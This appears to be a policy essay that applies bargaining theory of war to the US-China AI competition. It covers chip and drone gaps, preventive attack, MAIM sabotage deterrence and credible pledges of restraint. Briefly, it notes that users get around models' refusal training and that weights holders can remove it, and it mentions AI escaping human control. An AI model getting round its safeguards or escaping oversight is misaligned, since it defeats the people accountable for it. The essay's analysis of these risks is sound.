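Satellites could find Soviet missile complexes, which took about two years to build and had their own railway spurs. Satellites can also find data centers, and Epoch AI estimates their capacity partly from satellite images and the size of their cooling equipment. But the images don't show whether the computers inside are training a weapon system or answering customers' questions. Companies can also smuggle chips or rent them in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

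Models are harder to count than chips because a model is a file, which its owner can copy or keep secret. CAISI's comparison covers only models companies have released publicly. A government might have a better one, or might have fine-tuned an ordinary one for a task that no public test measures. Rankings also go out of date quickly, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's did within six weeks.

The code that makes a drone autonomous is easy to hide, and satellites can't show whether a ship's captain trusts his software enough to switch it on. Even for Ukraine, an ally that publicizes its production, estimates of this year's output differ by a factor of two.

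These difficulties could hide a real American deficit as easily as they could make one appear where none exists, and either error could mislead both sides in a negotiation. There is some reason to expect exaggeration, though, because military services get more money when a rival looks strong, technology companies benefit from talk of a race, and few people gain from a low estimate.

### Catching up and staying ahead

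The United States leads in general models and chips, so keeping pace there means preserving its lead. The lead in chips is large, and the main threat to it over the next two years is an American decision to sell them. The lead in models is only a few months, and Chinese companies can shorten it by training on American models or stealing them. Better security might therefore protect the lead in models as much as faster research would.

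The United States is behind in drones and their parts, so keeping pace means catching up. It needs a domestic or allied supply of motors, batteries and older chips more than it needs millions of short-range drones like Ukraine's. It also trails Ukraine and Russia in combat experience and speed of adoption. It can close those gaps mainly by training with people who have fought in Ukraine and by letting units reject equipment that does not work. Nobody can say with confidence whether it trails China in adoption.

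A shortage of drones is therefore a poor reason to speed up the development of more powerful general AI models, where the United States is already ahead. Building a battery factory would be a better first step toward closing the drone gap.

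## How a capability gap changes bargaining between states

War is expensive even for the winner, so a stronger rival should prefer to get what it wants by threats, and a country that expects to lose should prefer to give way. This complicates the warning from supporters of keeping pace that an enemy who sees a gap will be tempted to attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the puzzle that two states could always save lives and money by agreeing in advance to roughly what a war would produce. A theory of war therefore has to explain what stops them. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, Fearon's approach has since displaced older theories in widely used textbooks. His approach implies that a lasting gap that both sides understand is much less dangerous than one that is about to open.

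### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a disputed stretch of sea. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting also causes losses worth *a* to A and *b* to B, in the same units as the stake. A loss of 0.1 means that a state would give up a tenth of the sea to avoid the fighting itself.

War is worth *p* − *a* to A on average, so A will accept any share *x* that is at least that large. War is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Under a deal B keeps 1 − *x*, so it will accept as long as *x* is no more than *p* + *b*. Both states therefore prefer a deal to a war if A's share lies between

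*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so some deal exists whenever war costs anything at all.

If A's chance of winning is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If A then falls behind in military AI and its chance drops to 0.5, the range moves to 0.4 to 0.6 but stays just as wide. A has to accept worse terms, but war is no more likely. Lake and Wan write that, on this theory, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

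This is true only once the terms reflect the new balance of power. If A held 0.65 of the sea before the change, B has 0.35 but could now expect 0.4 from a war, so it will fight unless A gives up at least 0.05. A does so in the model, but a real government might refuse, especially if it had promised the territory to an ally. The United States cannot easily revise its promises to allies each time a rival improves its drones.

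Robotic weapons could also change the costs of war. If drones replaced soldiers and each side's cost fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the range at parity would shrink from 0.4–0.6 to 0.48–0.52. A deal would still exist, but small mistakes about where it lay could lead to war. Matching the rival's drones would not help with this problem, because two equal fleets of robots make war cheaper for both sides. (They might not make it cheaper at all if they went on to wreck each other's cities.)

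### When each side expects to do well

Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, while B thinks A's chance is 0.4. With costs of 0.1 each, A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will offer no more than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than *a* + *b*. With costs of only 0.02 each, a disagreement of five percentage points is enough.

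Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia knew much less, and refused to compromise with a country it considered weak. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

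States can also agree about who would win but misjudge how much the other side minds fighting. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and its cost of fighting is 0.1. A doesn't know B's cost, but thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it is 0.3 and a 25 percent chance that it is 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B accepts either way. If A demands 0.9, B accepts if its cost is 0.3 and fights if it is 0.1, and fighting is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand is therefore worth an average of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 to A, compared with 0.7 for the smaller one. So A demands 0.9 and accepts a 25 percent risk of a war that neither side wants.

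New robotic weapons could easily create this kind of uncertainty, because outsiders cannot tell how many lives the weapons would save on their owner's side. B could announce that it would now lose few lives in a war, but A would learn nothing from the announcement, because B would want A to believe it whether or not it was true.

### Why states hide or exaggerate their AI

Private information, which one side has and the other lacks, is dangerous mainly because states have reasons not to share it honestly. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms or conceal it to avoid countermeasures, and Nikita Khrushchev did both with Soviet missiles.

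Both are easier with AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which a state can visibly demonstrate, with AI, whose makers have often obscured how much of the work people did. For example, a video of a drone finding a tank proves little about the drone's AI if a pilot might have been steering.

A state may be unable to reveal a military advantage without losing it, even if it wants to be honest. Suppose an American agency uses AI to find a flaw in China's air defense network, and the flaw raises the American chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 percent. China might accept worse terms if it knew about the flaw. But the United States could prove that the flaw existed only by showing it, and Chinese engineers would then repair it. So the United States keeps the flaw secret, and the two governments bargain with different estimates of who would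 win. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of what is in dispute by fighting, they can still find a deal. If each would lose only 2 percent, no deal is acceptable to both, because the United States wants at least 58 percent and China will concede at most 52 percent.

Targeting software loses value once a rival sees how it works. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) notes that states have strategic reasons to hide which tasks they give to AI, what data they use and how they judge the results. A rival may therefore know that a ministry has bought a powerful model without knowing whether it works.

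Governments can make their claims more believable by doing something expensive or risky that a weaker state would not do. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilizing troops. A large data center is expensive and visible, but it shows that a state has computing power, not that its weapons work. A state could also use up one secret cyberattack to suggest that it has more, but a state with only one might do the same. Mobilizing troops is often more convincing because it creates a danger of war that a state unwilling to fight would avoid, but that danger also makes it a hazardous way to end a misunderstanding.

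Sarah Kreps hopes that advanced AI will help rivals predict each other's reactions. But a simulation of a blockade needs accurate facts about the other side's weapons and willingness to fight, which governments hide. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues more generally that failures to share information come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI will not fix them by default.

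Even complete openness might not produce agreement. No two great powers have fought with current AI, so analysts with the same data could honestly disagree about the outcome. Fearon attributes such disagreements to the limits of human reasoning and holds that perfectly rational states would not have them. For military AI, these disagreements may matter as much as secrecy.

### When power is about to shift

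War can also happen when nobody is mistaken about anything. Suppose the stake now yields 1 every year, forever. Each state has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit today. The whole stream is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. War imposes a one-off cost of 1 on each side, and the winner keeps the stake permanently.

Consider a rival at parity, with a 0.5 chance of winning. It expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. But the other state is about to finish a much better military AI, and from next year the rival's chance will be only 0.3. War will then be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to the rival, so the rising state will have to offer it only 2 to keep the peace. The most generous thing the rising state can do today is to hand over this year's entire stake. With that, the rival gets

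1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8,

which is less than 4, so it attacks.

Both states lose by this. The rising state also gets only 4 from a war, while a peace that gave the rival its 4 would leave the rising state with 6. It would gladly promise such a peace, but it would have to honor the promise after becoming stronger, when it could get more by breaking it. This is a commitment problem. Fearon emphasizes that the rival fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack.

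If the rival's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.45, war next year would still be worth 3.5 to it. It could then get up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 by waiting, which is more than it would get by fighting now, so a deal exists. No deal would exist if its chance were going to fall below about 0.43.

These numbers rest on Fearon's assumption that the rising state makes every demand and the rival can only accept or fight. Powell (2006) gives a more general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem*, which traces several causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power. Powell calculates the most that a rising state could credibly promise. If the rival's chance of winning is 0.3, the rising state can get 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting, so it would never accept less. But it might accept exactly 6 of the total 10 and leave the rival 4. Waiting would then give the rival 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, enough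 to prevent the war. If the rival's chance fell to 0.2, the rising state could get 7 by fighting and would leave the rival at most 3. Waiting would then give the rival at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so it would attack no matter which side made the offers.

| Rival's chance of winning next year | Most it gets by waiting if the rising state makes every demand | Most it gets by waiting under a credible promise | What it gets by fighting now |
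|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.15 | 5.95 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4 |

When the chance falls to 0.3, peace depends on how hard the rising state will press its advantage, so a reputation for moderation could prevent a war. At 0.2, moderation is no longer enough, because peace would require the rising state to accept less than it could win by force.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem, since a state that waits gives its enemy the chance to attack. If the single stake is again 1, each side's costs are 0.1, and whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.65, each must get at least 0.55 to make waiting worthwhile. A stake of 1 is too small to give both sides that much. Fearon doubts that leaders often face so extreme a case. The governments that exaggerated the benefits of attacking first in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the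 same weapons. He thinks such advantages are more likely to narrow the bargaining range and make misunderstandings more dangerous.

Commitment problems complicate the case for openness. Sharing information can prevent a war caused by mistaken estimates, but it can also confirm to a rival that it is about to fall behind. Powell describes how Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. If a laboratory proved that it was a year from a military breakthrough, a rival would no longer doubt its progress and might attack rather than wait.

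### How fast is too fast

The same fall from 0.5 to 0.3 need not cause a war if it happens slowly. Suppose the rival's chance of winning falls by 0.02 a year for ten years. Fighting is worth 4 to it in the first year. Next year its chance will be 0.48 and fighting will be worth 3.8, so if it waits and receives all of this year's stake, it gets 1 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 4.42. The rising state can keep the peace by handing over 0.58 of this year's stake, since 0.58 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 4.

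The rival will accept less in later years. Just before its chance of winning falls from 0.32 to 0.3, it will accept 0.4 of that year's stake. At every step in between, there is also a deal that both states would accept. After ten years the rival is as weak as it would have been after the sudden change, but the rising state never had to promise more than it could give at the time.

How slow a shift in power must be to avoid war depends on how much governments care about the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, the stake is worth 100 in total. If the cost of war rises in proportion, to 10, fighting at parity is worth 40 to the rival. If the rival's chance of winning will fall to 0.48 next year, fighting then will be worth 38. Even receiving the whole stake this year would leave the rival with only 1 + 0.99 × 38 = 38.62. The rival therefore attacks over a loss of two percentage points, because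 one year's concessions are tiny compared with a permanent loss of bargaining power.

Krainin (2015) found that a slow but persistent shift in power can cause a preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay. A government that expects its worst losses in five years may accept the terms it can get until then and put off fighting. A few peaceful years at the start of an AI competition therefore would not prove that a shift in power was harmless.

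### Bargaining over power itself

If a rising state's future strength is the problem, the state could agree to limit it. In the example with the sudden fall, it could restrict its new AI so that the rival's chance of winning dropped only to 0.45. The rival would then accept a deal worth 4, and the rising state would get the remaining 6 instead of the 4 it would get from a war.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved that shifts in power never cause war in a bargaining model where states can freely negotiate over what makes them powerful. His historical examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain had the largest navy, and the United States had announced plans for one "second to none." Under the treaty, five countries limited their fleets, and the United States destroyed ships it had started to build. He suspects that many such bargains leave no record, because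 a state that expects trouble if it builds may quietly decide not to.

The result also means that explaining war requires explaining why states cannot make this kind of deal. Chadefaux gives several reasons, and most apply to AI.

Knowledge is hard to hand over or destroy, since engineers who have learned how to train a military model cannot unlearn it. Chadefaux considers this a smaller problem than it looks, because knowledge usually needs material resources to have much effect. So an AI agreement could limit chips rather than knowledge. But if better algorithms let the same chips do more each year, the limit would have to tighten each year.

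Some capabilities also arrive all at once. A country either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, and it cannot offer a rival part of one. If an AI model suddenly made cyberattacks far more effective, its owner might be unable to give up enough power to reassure a rival without becoming vulnerable itself.

Giving up general AI would also mean losing its peacetime uses. A battleship does little except fight, but the same AI model can write software for a bank and look for flaws in a power grid. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth only to reassure its neighbors, and the United States would presumably be just as reluctant to give up its most profitable industry.

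Third countries and domestic politics also make limits harder to negotiate and keep. Limits that reassured China might leave the United States weaker against Russia. A new president could abandon them, and voters might see them as surrender. In 1930 someone tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after he signed a second naval agreement.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using the chips to back up such bargains. One guarantee would prevent AI development from significantly changing the balance of power among major states. A weaker one would allow the balance to change but rule out AI that threatened another country's sovereignty, especially by undermining its nuclear deterrent. The weaker guarantee seems easier to negotiate because it would let companies keep most of the economic benefits. Engineers would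 still have to turn a goal such as "do not undermine China's deterrent" into a rule that a chip could apply.

### What follows for American policy

In the model, falling behind weakens a state's bargaining position even if no war follows. If the American chance of winning dropped from 0.5 to 0.4 and stayed there, the United States would have to give up about another tenth of whatever was in dispute. This is a good reason to want parity, and the theory supports it more clearly than any other part of the argument for keeping pace. Whether it justifies the expense depends on how much a given drone or AI model changes the chance of winning.

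But catching up is also a shift in power. Suppose a rival has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now and expects it to fall to 0.5 next year because an American program is about to close the gap. The rival can get 5 by fighting now. If it waits and the United States makes every demand, it can get at most 1 this year and 4 from next year on, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 today. If the same change happens in two equal steps over two years, the United States can offer the rival a deal at least as good as fighting at each step. So a country that is behind in drones has some reason to build steadily rather than all at once, and to start early enough to have time to do so.

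Maintaining parity forever can also be expensive. Powell points out that states may fight if permanent deterrence costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose two equal states each get half the stake, but each must spend 0.15 a year to stay equal. Peace is then worth (0.5 − 0.15) × 10 = 3.5 to each of them. If winning a war would end the need for this spending, fighting is worth 4. An agreement to cut spending to 0.05 each would raise the value of peace to 4.5 without changing the military balance, so neither side would have a reason to fight.

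A state with superior capabilities gets better terms if its rivals expect that superiority to last and it arrives without a sudden jump. Preserving the American leads in general models and AI chips would not create a new shift in power, but racing to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage would create the largest and fastest shift. The fear of falling behind is a much better reason to preserve those leads than to race for a decisive advantage.

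The model's implications for restraint depend on whether both sides accept limits. Reciprocal limits that prevent a large shift in power can leave both sides better off, as Chadefaux's result shows. Unilateral restraint by the United States would also avoid an American surge, but if China kept building, the United States would become the declining state. It would then face worse terms and have a reason to attack while it still could. Advocates of unilateral restraint seldom discuss this danger, though it would be small if China's weapons changed the odds of victory only slightly.

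A pledge about how a state would use a future lead faces the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI allowed it to. It identifies two obstacles. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks serious today, such as damage to America's reputation, might seem trivial compared with the gains from dominating every rival. And by the time the promise was tested, the government might have new leaders, or its aims might have grown with its power. A pledge would be stronger if it came with steps that made breaking it very difficult or impossible.

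Patell and Guest also explain why a weaker pledge might be enough. The rival does not know that AI will bring such an advantage, or that the United States would abuse it. Return to the rival at parity that faces a fall to 0.3, and suppose it sees an even chance that the shift will happen and an even chance that the United States would exploit it. The chance of the bad outcome is then one in four. If the rival otherwise expects to be treated as an equal, waiting can give it

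1 + 0.9 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4) = 4.15,

so it no longer wants to attack. In this example the United States would have to persuade the rival only that the danger was below one in three. It could do much of that by making its promise more believable, without making it certain. On the same reasoning, officials who promise "overmatch" and lasting dominance make a preventive attack more tempting, whether or not they can deliver.

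### Where the assumptions fail

The theory has some statistical support. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimated how strong states could expect each other to become, and found that raising a rising state's expected chance of winning a future war made other states more likely to start a war against it. This evidence concerns conventional power in past conflicts, and AI may change the odds of winning by much less, particularly between countries with nuclear weapons.

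Particular wars are also hard to predict with this model. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a given war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. A government can use the model to help avoid dangerous situations, but not to predict whether next year's chip factory will start a war.

Governments can do more than fight or make concessions. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the usual bargaining model. These barriers leave less to divide, which can weaken a declining state's incentive to attack, so the result may be peace at an economic cost. American chip controls go further because they are also meant to slow China's rise. If they work, they reduce the shift in power that would worry Washington. But Beijing can also see from them how the United States might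 use a larger lead.

The model also depends on states being able to divide what they are fighting over. Control of Taiwan's government is hard to divide, and nationalism makes small concessions look large. Fearon thinks side payments or links to other issues can usually get around this. Powell points out that even when the prize is indivisible, two states would do better to draw lots, with the same odds each would have in a war, than to fight. But no government would honor the result if it lost, so indivisibility also becomes a commitment problem.

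The theory's most important assumption may be that each state acts like one careful person. Lake and Wan call doubts about leaders' rationality the major challenge to the theory, and they note that the people who decide on war often have different incentives from the country as a whole. A president who would lose office for conceding a tenth of a disputed sea may prefer a war in which the country loses a fifth of it.

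## Whether an AI lead would provoke a preventive attack

A government has a reason to attack preventively only if it expects to lose a great deal of power and doesn't trust the winner to show restraint. Better drones are unlikely to frighten a nuclear power that much. General AI might, if it gave one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting lead that no rival could resist. Rivals would most fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", which is exploiting such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think it is far from clear that AI can provide this kind of advantage, since the country that held it would have to keep any retaliation against itself bearable. But a rival might still attack because it wrongly believed that another country would gain one.

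### What would make an attack tempting

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) offers a framework for judging this danger. According to Clark's (2025) summary in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, the framework has four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses the attacker would suffer, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway.

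An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these changes to come fast and the first country to develop AGI to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. The Pentagon's trouble fielding even simple drones suggests that a lead in AI models could take years to produce a lead on the battlefield, although AI has changed work at American military headquarters much faster.

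Whether a preventive attack is worthwhile depends on its effectiveness and cost. In the previous section's bargaining example, a sudden fall in a rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3 cut the value of its position from 4 to 2. Suppose the rival could try to prevent that loss by bombing data centers, at a cost of 1. The attack would be worthwhile only if it had a more than 50 percent chance of working. If hackers could secretly attempt the same thing at a cost of 0.1, a chance of just over 5 percent would be enough. But the victim would probably rebuild. With a discount factor of 0.9, postponing a loss of 2 by one year is worth only 0.2, so an attack that only caused a one-year delay would have to cost less than that.

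A government that expects war or extortion later has less to lose by fighting now. That expectation depends partly on the rival's conduct. If a country makes harsh demands whenever it has an advantage, others learn to fear its next one.

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions, but its second refers to preventive "attacks" rather than preventive war, which leaves room for sabotage that never becomes a war. Both conclusions are judgments rather than measured frequencies, because no country has had AGI.

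The only country with AGI would know that it worked and might be able to use it to make an attack cheaper and more effective, while a country that was behind would have to act on a forecast. If this reasoning is right, the United States should worry about its own temptation to attack as well as China's, because it is more likely than China to get AGI first.

China may not want to stop American research, since bombing the laboratories would destroy work it could steal. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that Beijing could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to make better use of it.

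### Why nuclear retaliation probably survives

James Fearon argues in the same collection that to dominate a nuclear power, the owner of AGI would need either a first strike that eliminated the country's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect missile defense. He thinks even a superintelligent AI is unlikely to provide either.

His first reason is that intelligence does not overcome physical limits or supply missing information. If a general chooses between attack routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the route before the order goes out. A submarine captain could choose a course in the same way.

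The attacker would also have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. If the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 hidden weapons, its chance of destroying all of them would be about 13 percent (0.99^200).

Nobody could realistically test the plan either. Engineers can try out air traffic control software and correct its mistakes, but a disarming strike on a particular country would happen only once. An AI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on untested assumptions, and a president who relied on it would risk losing several cities if it was wrong.

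Cyberattacks don't remove these difficulties. The defender can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks. Even if an attacker disabled the system, the effect would probably be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

A very good missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo, partly because it was concerned about American missile defenses. If AI made missile submarines easy to find at sea, countries could put them in large lakes such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where an enemy's antisubmarine forces could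 not reach them.

North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but because it has a small nuclear arsenal, Washington cannot safely invade and has been unable to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

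Suppose AGI gives a country a 90 percent chance of winning a conventional war over something it values at 10, and the fighting itself would bring losses of 1. If invading also carries a 10 percent chance of losing cities it values at 100, the war's expected value is 9 − 1 − 10 = −2. A threat to start that war is not very believable, which limits what the weaker country can be forced to concede. This weakens both the fear that losing the AI race would put the United States at China's mercy and China's motive to attack the United States before America wins that race.

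Nuclear deterrence protects a country's survival much better than its lesser interests. Few people would believe a threat to risk nuclear war over an uninhabited reef. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, though he thinks mobile and hidden missile launchers would make this harder. His argument therefore undermines the case for racing to dominance but leaves the case for keeping pace in conventional weapons mostly intact.

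Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, except that the country might then have worse problems than nuclear weapons. OpenAI poses a more realistic challenge, a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so that the decade to 2040 brings a century of progress at the old rate. The defender could probably find countermeasures, but a navy that expects to use its submarines for decades might not adopt them in time. Fearon also expects that better first-strike options would lead to costly arms buildups, and that in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He gives good reasons to doubt that AI can disarm a nuclear power, but weaker reasons to expect a calm transition.

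### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right, his argument may not reassure Chinese leaders. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are correct. He compares a China facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war against the United States out of strategic desperation.

Foreign governments may also misunderstand who controls American AI. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A company's boast about superintelligence could therefore alarm Beijing as much as a statement from the Pentagon.

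Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a trap in warning governments about AI, because officials need to understand how powerful it could become, but those who do may be more willing to attack a rival to stop it. Mueller advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. That advice is hard to follow because companies attract investors with large promises. Washington has limited influence over what they say, but it could at least tone down its own promises of dominance.

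Mueller also stresses that fear does not lead to war unless deterrence fails. He says a country can discourage attacks on its AI projects by protecting them, threatening retaliation, or reassuring its rival so that peace looks more attractive. The threat of retaliation deters missile attacks well, since everyone would know who had launched them, but it works poorly against saboteurs who expect to remain hidden. The ability to trace attacks is therefore valuable whichever approach a country prefers.

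Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened data centers with spare capacity if AGI depends on giant data centers. These sites would threaten nobody directly, but they would make it harder for a rival to stop a bid for dominance. If Beijing saw its ability to sabotage American AI as its last protection, it might want to act before they were finished. As with catching up in drones, building early and gradually would reduce this danger. Data centers may also need protection from wars unrelated to an AI race. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

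### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that countries could use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace, an idea they call "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from dangerous groups and keeping the United States competitive in AI.

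Mazarr explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the argument for expecting a preventive attack starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether or not the rival controlled it. On this argument, the country would disable the project before it succeeded, beginning perhaps with covert interference in model training and ending with physical attacks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, mentions strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training requires. If every government expects this response, none should try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

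Mazarr, who works at RAND, thinks the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a bombing campaign but weaker against sabotage, because a hacker might ruin an important training run without touching most of the targets. But sabotage can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, and a country that revealed how it planned to get into a rival's computers would help the rival keep it out.

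A government would also struggle to judge when to attack. AI improves in many small steps, and intelligence agencies may not know how far a rival has got. An early attack could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway, and a late one might meet defenses that superintelligence had made impenetrable. A government that fears sabotage therefore has a reason to hurry and to hide its progress, which would make its rival even more nervous. Mazarr and two colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

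The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because the Cold War balance rested on the ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM would require each country to remain ready to strike first. MAIM works best if AI projects are easy to damage, which conflicts with the advice to harden them. Mueller notes that keeping American AI vulnerable would be difficult anyway, because it is large, has many redundant parts and is mostly privately owned.

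Fearon's argument further weakens the case for MAIM. If nuclear weapons would still protect China from an American superintelligence, China has less reason to risk a war by attacking the American project. The case for MAIM is stronger if the danger is an AI escaping human control, since the threat of nuclear retaliation would not deter an accident. But a government would have to be sure that sabotage would stop the AI and not just interrupt the people trying to control it. Fearon takes no position on the danger of an AI escaping control.

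Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all a society that could withstand attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

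Mazarr's plan depends partly on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He reports that most Chinese experts also see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. If AI started improving itself very quickly, they might change their minds. Resilience would still be useful, but a promise not to attack would be much harder to maintain.

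### Promising not to exploit a lead

The United States could also keep its lead and promise not to use it to dominate others. Patell and Guest examine how it could make that promise believable.

In the model, the United States is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained United States gains nothing from trampling China. China doesn't know which type it faces, and must decide whether to attack before the United States obtains its advantage. Suppose that trampling China would be worth 6 to an aggressive United States, and that a preventive war would lower each side's payoff by 1.

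Washington cannot reassure China by making a sacrifice, because an aggressive United States would make the same one. If giving up 0.5 persuades China not to attack, a restrained United States loses 0.5 instead of 1, while an aggressive one dominates China later and comes out 5.5 ahead. China therefore cannot tell from the sacrifice which kind of United States it faces. A commitment to make sacrifices over many years fails for the same reason, as long as Washington has to make them whether or not it keeps its promise.

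A large enough penalty can deter the United States from breaking its promise not to trample China. An aggressive US government would gain 6 by breaking its word, so reputational damage of 2 would still leave it 4 ahead. If the penalty is at least 6, even an aggressive government has nothing to gain, and China no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces.

Making the penalty that large would be hard, since a dominant country would have little reason to worry about its reputation abroad, and American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to China and made the country stronger. The penalty would also have to restrain the most aggressive government that might plausibly take over later, not just the one that made the promise.

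Congress could raise the penalty somewhat by demanding a say before any first strike, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as an operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

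The United States could also put up a deposit that it would lose if it broke its promise. For example, it could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and keep using them remotely. The host could destroy them if the United States tried to overpower anyone. Because the United States could still use the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely, whereas it could wait for an ordinary deposit to be repaid and then attack. But it might seize the chips by force, or become so rich from AI that it no longer cared about losing them.

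Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. American companies could train their models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But users often get around such training, and anyone with a model's weights can remove it cheaply. China would have to check the models it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a model that followed its training might invent a weapon that worked without the model, or help build a successor with no restrictions.

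Restrictions on weapons may be easier to check. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attacks has to determine who started the fighting, and either side might try to fool it. Restricting a weapon to a certain area is simpler, because it only has to detect its location. But such limits would reassure China only if they covered most of the American arsenal. A more drastic idea is a switch that automatically cuts power to important American military data centers after an American first strike, though an enemy might fake evidence of a strike to trigger it.

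Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with the alternatives, not that it is the best policy.

### Comparing the risks

In the previous section's example, a rival had reason to attack only if it saw more than a one-in-three chance that it would both fall behind suddenly and be harmed as a result. Suppose Beijing sees a 60 percent chance that an American sprint will produce a decisive advantage, and a 70 percent chance that Washington would exploit that advantage. The combined chance is 42 percent, so Beijing attacks. A pledge that lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of exploitation to 50 percent would reduce the combined chance to 30 percent and prevent the attack.

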